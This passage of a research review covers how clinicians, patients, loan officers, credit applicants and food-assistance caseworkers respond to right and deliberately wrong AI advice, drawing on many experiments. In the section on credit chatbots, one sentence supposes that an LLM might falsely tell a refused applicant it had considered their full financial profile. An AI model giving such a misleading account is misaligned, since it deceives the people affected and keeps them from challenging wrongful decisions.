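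When trust and reliance are correlated, it is often unclear which came first. In the flood experiment, people who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to switch, but they rated it after deciding. Seeing the assistant as competent may therefore have been either a cause or a result of following it.

None of the five experiments in the table compared right advice with wrong advice, so they can't show whether a persona makes people worse at detecting errors. They also tested short encounters. A caseworker who has worked with Clara every day for a year may respond differently, and so may someone who is very unsure of the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which warmth nudged people to accept AI answers mainly when they were uncertain.

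First-person language is not clearly an exception. The phrase "I'm not sure" changed what people did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but it also expresses doubt about the answer, so the experiment is better evidence about expressed doubt than about the word "I".

### Titles and implied credentials

A professional title makes a more specific claim than a friendly tone does. "Dr Clara" implies that someone has trained, passed examinations and can lose a licence for bad advice, none of which is true of an LLM. None of the experiments above varied whether the chatbot had a professional title. Genç and colleagues came closest, with chatbots that sounded authoritative but didn't claim a qualification.

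Research on the apparent source of advice offers some indirect evidence. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Specialists can assess a scan directly, so they may have little need to go by the source. A false title could matter more to patients, who often can't assess a scan themselves, but the radiologists' results don't show whether it does.

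Genç and colleagues cite another donation experiment in which chatbots that people took for humans raised more money. A human name or portrait might therefore matter most when it makes people think they are talking to a person. That is less likely with a caseworker using a tool that everyone in the office knows is software.

California has legislated without waiting for better experiments. Its AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars AI systems and their advertising from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. The law applies to companies that develop or deploy these systems, and the state boards that license health professionals can enforce it. Each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

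A symptom checker that signs its messages "Clara, MD" would clearly fall under the law. A misleading title is also easier for a regulator to identify than excessive warmth, because the regulator doesn't have to measure how much users trusted the chatbot. But the law covers only implied licences in health care. It doesn't stop a lender from calling its chatbot a "senior credit analyst", and a medical chatbot with no title can still give wrong advice in a kind and confident voice.

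## Clinical decisions when the advice is wrong

A doctor who doubts an LLM's diagnosis can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, though doctors don't always check advice when they can. A patient at home usually has only the symptoms and the chatbot's answer, and may not know which symptoms matter. According to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, so errors should be harder for patients to catch.

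### Flawed advice for physicians trained in AI

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of deliberately flawed LLM advice, and their *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

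Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

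| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect in the three with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in correct first choices on the flawed cases was about 29 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

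The paper attributes the drop to automation bias, but no group in the trial was assigned to work without AI advice. On the three altered cases, one group had wrong advice and the other had correct advice, so the gap between them combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of useful help. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the advice could still score below a colleague who had the correct answer on the screen. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

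### Physicians with a model that outperforms them

Physicians often gain little even from a model that is usually right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians complex written cases. Some could use GPT-4 and ordinary references, and the rest could use only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

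The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they tested none of these explanations. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through cases with LLMs. The clinicians readily typed in the case details, but then scanned the reply for a single cue that confirmed their view and moved on. Reading this way could lead someone to overlook a good suggestion or fail to notice a bad one, though the study was too small to show how common the habit is.

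A different trial made the advice much easier to use. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed another 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. They read a prepared reply for the first two questions and could chat with the model for the last two.

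Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Much of the improvement came on the first question, where only 12% had initially chosen to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% had chosen a stress test within two or three days, and 26% had chosen a return visit in a week.

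The prepared advice on that question was right, so the trial shows that physicians will change their minds but doesn't test whether they can tell when they should. The trial also had no group that reconsidered their answers without AI. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Most physicians had started with that answer, so the same tool could have confirmed their mistake a year later.

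Rahdari and colleagues describe a third trial, in which 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. Across the three trials, the model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it would help.

### Members of the public

The gap is wider for people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical situations written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search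 engine.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The LLMs alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No worse than the LLM users |

Information was lost both when users wrote to the models and when they chose a final answer. Users often left out details that the models had received when working alone. In a sample of 30 conversations, about half of the opening messages contained only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but far fewer users put one in their final answer. The models typically offered several possibilities, and users had little basis for choosing among them.

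Small differences in wording could change the advice. When two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A doctor would probably have asked how suddenly the headache began, but a patient may not mention it without knowing that it matters.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested how a patient's account affects LLM diagnoses. Six LLMs diagnosed 1,273 exam cases, first from the full text and then in conversation with a simulated patient. Conversation alone changed each model's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient's account reflected a cognitive bias. For example, a real patient convinced they have indigestion might play down the pain in their arm.

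In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients didn't predict how badly real users would do. Real people misread answers, lose patience and choose between suggestions, so a simulation in which the model makes the final diagnosis leaves out some sources of error.

These studies show that a layperson can end up with a wrong answer even when the model can produce the right one. We can't tell from them exactly how much worse patients are than doctors at catching errors, because Bean and colleagues didn't plant wrong advice and no trial above gave both groups the same task.

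### What changes the value of AI advice

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Each study had at least 30 participants and examined a factor that might change how clinicians viewed the AI, whether they followed it or how well they performed.

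| Factor | Studies | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's expertise | 34 | AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two |
| Explanations | 19 | Performance improved in five studies, didn't change in six and got worse in two |
| Whether the advice was right | 13 | Wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten studies that measured this |
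| Attitude to AI beforehand | 11 | Attitudes influenced acceptance of advice in ten, but none tested the effect on performance |
| Displayed certainty | 2 | Performance improved in one, but fell when the AI appeared highly certain |
| Time limits | 1 | AI made up for the harm done by time pressure |
| Order of presentation | 1 | Performance was higher when clinicians saw the advice first |

The review's results for explanations were mixed. Three studies found that explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, while two others found that they lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice. These mixed results fit the experiments with medical students and lay people, in which explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive.

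In one study, clinicians agreed with the AI more when it told them what to do than when it presented information neutrally. "Call the police" and "this patient may be at risk of violence" could be based on the same assessment, but the first leaves less of the decision to the clinician.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians should base their trust in the AI on how accurate it is compared with them. This helps explain the mixed results for expertise, since a specialist who outperforms the AI gains little from following it, while a junior doctor may gain a lot. But clinicians in the reviewed studies often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and a suitable overall level of trust doesn't solve that problem.

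### Experience helps most when the AI is wrong

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows why researchers need to test experts separately on wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into categories by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

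| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the suggestions were correct, but by about 26 points when they were wrong. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. An evaluation that used only correct suggestions would have shown little difference between the groups.

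An AI can also mislead users by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it compared wrong advice with no advice.

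In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. Adding or removing the AI label therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

Clinicians may lose skill if they use AI all the time. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use at their centres and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, the endoscopists would also be less able to notice what the AI misses.

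### Order and time pressure

The review's only study of whether advice should come before or after the physician's own answer seems to conflict with the small comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which physicians who saw LLM text before answering deferred to it more. But deferring to an AI that is usually right can improve average performance even when physicians miss more of its errors. Hospitals that choose an order based on overall accuracy could therefore choose the one in which physicians catch fewer errors.

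Time pressure raises a similar problem. In the study that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, but those with AI kept up with colleagues who had no limit by relying on the AI. That works while the advice is good, but a doctor without time to reach an independent diagnosis has less chance of noticing that the AI's diagnosis doesn't fit. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, because the study's main finding is about average performance, not how clinicians performed when the advice was wrong.

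Isolation, like haste, can make clinicians less likely to check advice. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with general practice trainees in Germany, who said that having few colleagues at hand made LLMs more useful but also made it more tempting to accept suggestions without enough checking. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs. Three acknowledged a case in which an LLM's answer had almost strongly influenced them.

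### Liability

Doctors usually remain responsible for the decision, but there is no simple legal rule for when they should follow AI. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. In September 2026, Daniel Sokol reported in an opinion article that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

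Legal responsibility could make doctors check more carefully. It could also make them reluctant to overrule an AI warning, because the warning will still be in the record if the patient gets worse. Neither effect is well supported, because the trials above didn't vary who would be blamed for a mistake. Sokol recommends that doctors record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, beyond the fact that the system produced it. Having to write down a reason may help doctors notice when they don't have one, though this is also untested.

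### From written cases to real patients

Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinics, and only three used LLMs. Most of the others asked clinicians to interpret images or written cases, often with simulated AI. With written cases, researchers can know the right answer and plant errors safely. But someone has already decided which facts to include, and the clinician can't examine the patient or arrange to see them again the next day.

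The experiments take away many of doctors' usual checks, which could make doctors look worse at catching errors than they are. Written cases could also make them look better, because the facts provided are the same whatever the doctor thinks of the AI's advice, whereas in a real consultation a wrong suggestion can affect which questions the doctor asks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received AI suggestions while they were still talking to the patient, which is closer to a real consultation. This paper too reports signs of overreliance.

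The error rates are another reason not to apply the percentages directly. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the main set. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with a real AI system and 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women without increasing the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because of the AI, but they found more overall.

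Jackson and colleagues cite two real deployments in which clinicians dismissed AI recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't improve. These clinicians behaved more like the German dermatologists, who kept most of their wrong answers despite correct advice, than like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

A doctor can dismiss a false alarm at the bedside, but even a careful doctor can't tell how often a warning system misses cases without comparing its alerts with outcomes across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

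## Credit decisions by lenders and applicants

A lender can't check a credit model as thoroughly as a hospital can check a sepsis warning system. The hospital can find out how many cases its system missed because those patients fall ill either way, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The loan officer and the applicant might each notice a mistake. The officer sees the model's recommendation and may be able to override it, while the applicant sees the decision, sometimes with an explanation, and may be able to challenge it.

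European law restricts purely automated decisions about people, which gives lenders a reason to involve a loan officer. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) warn that the officer may rubber-stamp the system's output. They interpret a European Court of Justice ruling about Schufa, a German credit bureau, to mean that a decision still counts as automated if the person making it relies heavily on that output.

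### Errors that show up late or never

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender that since July 2024 has judged its officers partly on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. This measure misses recent mistakes, because a loan approved last month has had little time to default.

A lender can have a good repayment record and still wrongly refuse many applicants. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 applications and 40 of the borrowers default, so 95% of its loans go well. If 120 of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid, most of its refusals were wrong, but its repayment rate is still 95%. To find out how many refusals were wrong, the lender would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse.

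Loan officers have limited chances to learn from experience whether a recommendation to refuse was wrong. An officer who always follows such recommendations never sees one proved wrong. An officer who overrides one takes a visible risk, because a default will count against them, while a wrongly refused applicant just goes elsewhere. Applicants know only their own case, but they know their income and debts, so they may be the only people able to notice a wrongful refusal.

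### Can applicants spot a wrong refusal?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect applicants' ability to judge lenders' decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, published the experiment. The 8,860 participants, UK adults from an online panel, each saw five fictional credit applications. They imagined that they were the applicant, read the lender's decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers.

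The researchers built a simple model from real credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of the five decisions were right, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

- **Wrong data.** The model's data included a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed had never existed.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The model refused an applicant because of debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
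- **A relevant factor ignored.** The model took no account of an applicant's income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The baseline listed all the data the model could have used, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but not how the model had used it. The second type listed only the factors the model had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third added sources and averages for those factors. The fourth also stated the exact rule. In one example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule accepts an applicant with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the last 24 months, which means none of either.

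The table shows how often people judged each decision correctly with the data description, and the difference in percentage points with the other explanations.

| Decision | Data description | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | Same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
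| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Explaining the model's logic made people less likely to notice when it was flawed. When the model ignored the applicant's income, under a third of those who saw its rule challenged the refusal, compared with about half of those who saw a description of the data.

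People given explanations other than the data description were less likely to object when the model was wrong, although they felt better equipped to do so. With the data description, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and the other explanations raised this by 4 to 6 points. The share who thought they had enough information rose from 62% to between 74% and 78%. People given the other explanations were also 16 to 18 points more likely to identify the factor that mattered most to the model.

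The data description didn't lead people to challenge more of the correct refusals, so it didn't just make them more suspicious. However, the correctly refused application was easy to judge because the applicant had four recent debt collection accounts and was using 96% of a £400 credit limit. A small increase in suspicion might therefore not have shown up.

### Two hypotheses about the explanations

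Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they call speculative. The first is that simple errors are easier to spot when there is less to read. This would explain why two of the fuller explanations helped people find the wrong data. None of the fuller explanations helped with any other error. The two that helped gave more detail about the model's logic but listed fewer pieces of data, so the false debt collection account would have stood out. If the model had used more factors, the advantage might have disappeared or reversed.

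The second hypothesis is that people who see the model's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the logic itself makes sense. Suppose the rule is to refuse anyone with a debt collection account, and the applicant has one. A reader who checks only whether the refusal follows from the rule doesn't consider the applicant's £180,000 income.

Comparing the last two columns gives the best evidence for this second idea, because those explanations differed only in whether they stated the rule. Stating the rule lowered detection of wrong data by 2 points, of too much weight on one factor by 12 and of the ignored factor by 5.

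The comparison with the data description is harder to interpret. The data description listed the applicant's income next to an average of about £43,000 for past applicants, while the other explanations left out whatever the model had ignored, including income. Everyone could see the income in the applicant's profile, but only the group given the data description saw how unusual it was. Some of the 11- to 15-point drop may therefore come from not seeing the average rather than from seeing the model's logic.

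People could also disagree about what counts as an error. Participants could check the refusal based on wrong data against the profile, but the other two refusals were wrong only because Belton and colleagues predicted that the applicant wouldn't miss a payment. Someone who accepts that a lender may refuse a rich person with unpaid debts hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. A real applicant would also have more reason to object to a refusal than a participant who was paid for correct answers.

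The conflict between confidence and performance matters for how lenders test their messages. The FCA doesn't specifically require firms to explain AI decisions, but under its Consumer Duty rules it expects them, where appropriate, to test whether communications support good outcomes. A lender that tested these explanations by asking customers whether they had enough information would have chosen the version with the rule, even though that version led to the worst judgements.

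### Confidence scores on loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked members of the public to act as loan officers. The 288 online participants, most with little lending experience, practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it, earning £0.12 for each correct decision. A sixth of them worked without AI. The others saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and most of them also saw an explanation. They were told the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right on only five of the final eight applications.

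Participants followed recommendations with high confidence scores significantly more often. The published results for each loan give these averages:

| Recommendation | Confidence score | Loans | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

When the AI showed a low confidence score, people followed right advice 31 percentage points less often but wrong advice only 7 points less often. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, underconfident labels also led people to reject good advice. The loan comparison is rough because the loans differed and only one combined wrong advice with a low score. Participants also didn't make a decision before seeing the advice, so some who "followed" the AI would have made the same decision without it.

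Overall, people with AI advice made the right decision 52% of the time, slightly better than chance and worse than if they had always followed the AI. They rated loans with high scores about 0.4 points easier on a seven-point difficulty scale. Cau and Spano had expected low scores to make people think harder for themselves. The difficulty ratings are consistent with this, but people got only about half of the low-scoring loans right, so any extra thinking didn't help much.

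The confidence scores were a poor guide to whether a recommendation was right. Among the loans the researchers selected, two of the four high-scoring recommendations were right, compared with three of the four low-scoring ones. The scores were a measure of the model's uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rather than the probability of being right. The low ones ranged from 9% to 43%, whereas a system choosing between "accept" and "reject" should give its own choice at least a 50% probability of being right. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a confidence score, but it can't show how much a well-calibrated one would help.

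Cau and Spano also compared four styles of explanation:

| Style | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Examples | Three similar applications and the AI's prediction for each |
| Factors | A bar chart of how much each detail counted for or against the applicant |
| Rule | An "if-then" rule that led to the recommendation |
| Counterfactuals | Three altered versions of the application that would have changed the result |

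None of them improved accuracy significantly at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by factors (p = 0.035). The paper's abstract nevertheless says that counterfactuals improved accuracy.

A follow-up analysis makes the effect of counterfactuals less clear. According to the paper, counterfactuals led people to follow correct advice more often but tended to make them less accurate when the advice was correct. On a yes-or-no decision, following correct advice and being accurate are the same thing, so one can't rise while the other falls. The paper seems to present interaction terms, which compare effects between conditions, as the effects themselves.

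Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than factor charts. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covered loan applications and online advertising, also found counterfactuals unpopular with users. This is awkward for lenders, because a counterfactual such as "we would have approved you if your card balance were £500 lower" at least shows a refused applicant what to change.

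### Explanations people avoid

The experiments by Belton and colleagues and by Cau and Spano showed participants the explanation, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see one. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real $10,000 loans, with access to an AI's predictions of default. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, the participants were recruited online. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

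Some explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that a prediction depends on race can follow it, collect the bonus and feel no guilt. People avoided explanations less when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. That supports Chan's interpretation, because people who only wanted to save time would have skipped financial explanations too.

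A second experiment found that people also skip explanations for a reason unrelated to guilt. Participants undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented their own private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through how different explanations would affect the decision. Suppose an officer knows that an applicant's income dipped because of parental leave. The officer should probably override an AI recommendation to refuse credit if it was based on the dip, but not if it was based on missed payments. The explanation would show which case applies, but to see its value before reading it, the officer has to imagine both.

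A dollar is a small incentive, and the participants didn't have a lender's legal duties. A real loan officer could have more to gain from not knowing, but also more to fear from a discrimination claim, and the experiment doesn't show which would matter more. Still, it suggests that showing an explanation only when officers click a button may do little to inform those who most need to read it.

### Professional loan officers

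Most evidence about professional loan evaluators comes from field studies. In *The Power of Disagreement*, human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. Their joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* presents this as evidence for encouraging officers to question AI. But in the same article, Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains that the experiment varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. Those who saw the reasons didn't disagree much more often, but they were more likely to override the algorithm when its reasons seemed inconsistent, and those overrides were more likely to improve the decision. Too much disagreement made decisions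 worse. A general instruction to be sceptical could therefore do harm, particularly as the algorithm was already very accurate.

According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals, the errors missing from ordinary lending records, without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine with extensive information alone or explanations alone, but they lowered the default rate when they had both. They connected newly noticed details with others they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed the machine's mistakes. The two papers share an author and have similar designs, so they may not independently confirm each other.

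Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped these evaluators but made the FCA's participants worse at finding two of the three errors. Differences in training and in the kind of error may each explain part of this. A reason can expose a mistake when it conflicts with something else the reader can see, such as the applicant's file or another of the algorithm's reasons. The false debt collection account created such a conflict, and two of the fuller explanations helped people notice it. A bad rule that the lender has applied correctly creates no conflict, so the reader has to know enough about lending to question the rule.

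Chen and colleagues analysed ordinary business records rather than experimental data. At the Chinese lender, an AI recommends whether to approve a small-business loan and on what terms. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

The officers were far from rubber-stamping the AI's decisions, but that doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted it. The company had brought officers back in 2023 to overturn some refusals, because a cap on interest rates was making the AI refuse too many applicants. The records cover only approved loans, so they don't show how often officers agreed with a refusal or rejected someone the AI would have accepted.

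Chen and colleagues estimate that the loan officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the loan amount on average, although the officers did better in 52% of cases. They did relatively well when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as a borrower's suppliers, family support or explanation of a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower or lagged behind colleagues in approvals, and when they made decisions late on Fridays or just before dinner.

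These are correlations, and officers may have had more to write about promising borrowers. But *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* also found that people contribute most outside the standard data. A machine-learning model handled financial figures much better than loan officers did, but the officers used striking figures, such as a jump in cash flow, to decide where to ask questions.

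Other field experiments give mixed support for human discretion. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithmic and human decisions on car loans and found that the algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. It did not test people advised by an algorithm. Costello, Down and Mehta studied professional lenders who extend trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All of the lenders used an automated recommendation, and half had more freedom to depart from it. According to Chen and colleagues, the lenders with more freedom reduced credit risk more on average.

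### Credit advice in conversation

None of these lending studies tested a chatbot that discusses a loan with an officer or applicant. Their participants saw scores, tables, charts, rules or reports. The Chinese lender's AI sometimes uses LLMs to analyse applications, but Chen and colleagues did not study how the wording of the AI's reports affected the officers' decisions.

The closest evidence comes from investing, where clients in one small experiment preferred an extraverted LLM adviser that gave worse advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank, in which customers followed investment advice more when a human adviser was involved than when it came from AI alone. But unlike an investor deciding what to do with their own money, a refused borrower has to work out whether someone else's decision was wrong.

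Conversation could help applicants spot the error that the FCA's participants missed most often. An applicant could ask, "Did you take my income into account?", and a truthful "no" would give them grounds to challenge the decision. But an LLM could also reply that the lender had "considered your full financial profile", and the applicant might then drop the complaint.

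## Public-sector decisions by caseworkers and citizens

Someone refused food assistance usually has no other office to apply to, whereas a refused borrower can try another lender. The rules are complicated enough that many American applicants get help from caseworkers at nonprofit organisations. These caseworkers advise people on whether to apply, what income to report and which expenses to deduct, but they don't decide claims. If their advice is wrong, a household may never claim money it is entitled to.

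### An experiment on food assistance

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM suggestions help caseworkers answer questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, with four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions and was asked not to look anything up. The questions covered mistakes that auditors often find in SNAP cases. One question concerned a client who wanted to deduct travel costs for a medical appointment, which the rules allow only if the client is 60 or over or disabled.

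A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written the suggestions beforehand, and SNAP experts helped pick the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible incorrect one for each question. The researchers chose which of the two to show so that each caseworker's chatbot had one of ten accuracy levels, from 53% to 100%.

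| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, partly because the questions were hard. But the averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. The next table covers the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues classed them as easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did.

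| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. The paper describes this fall as about two thirds, but its published figures show a drop from 75.0% to 29.7%, a relative fall of 60%, and are based on only four questions.

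No caseworker answered before seeing the suggestion, so we can't calculate the two rates of appropriate reliance directly. We can estimate them roughly by assuming that suggestions only moved people towards the recommended answer. Across the 35 questions, 62% of answers would have been wrong without help, and right suggestions corrected 56% of those. Wrong suggestions led to errors in 51% of the answers that would have been right. The caseworkers were therefore almost as ready to follow a wrong suggestion as a right one.

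The German dermatologists were also poor at telling right advice from wrong, but they mostly ignored both. The caseworkers followed the advice much more often. They knew less about their subject, saw written reasons and hadn't already committed to an answer, and any of these differences could explain why.

The same figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. On the hard questions, suggestions would raise accuracy if more than about 17% of them were right, because caseworkers got few of these questions right on their own. On the easy questions, more than about 81% would have to be right. Nava, a company that took part in the research, had built a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, which scored between 76% and 82% on the experiment's sets of questions. It may well do better on easy questions, so this doesn't show that it would do harm. The figures do suggest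 that caseworkers have more to gain from asking a chatbot about rules they don't know than from using it to check rules they do.

### Why better chatbots stopped helping

On hard questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct got 65% right, compared with 22% for the control group. In the other 35% of cases, they saw the correct suggestion but chose a different answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy rose in step with the chatbot's up to about 80%, then lagged, with a wide gap once the chatbot was more than 90% accurate.

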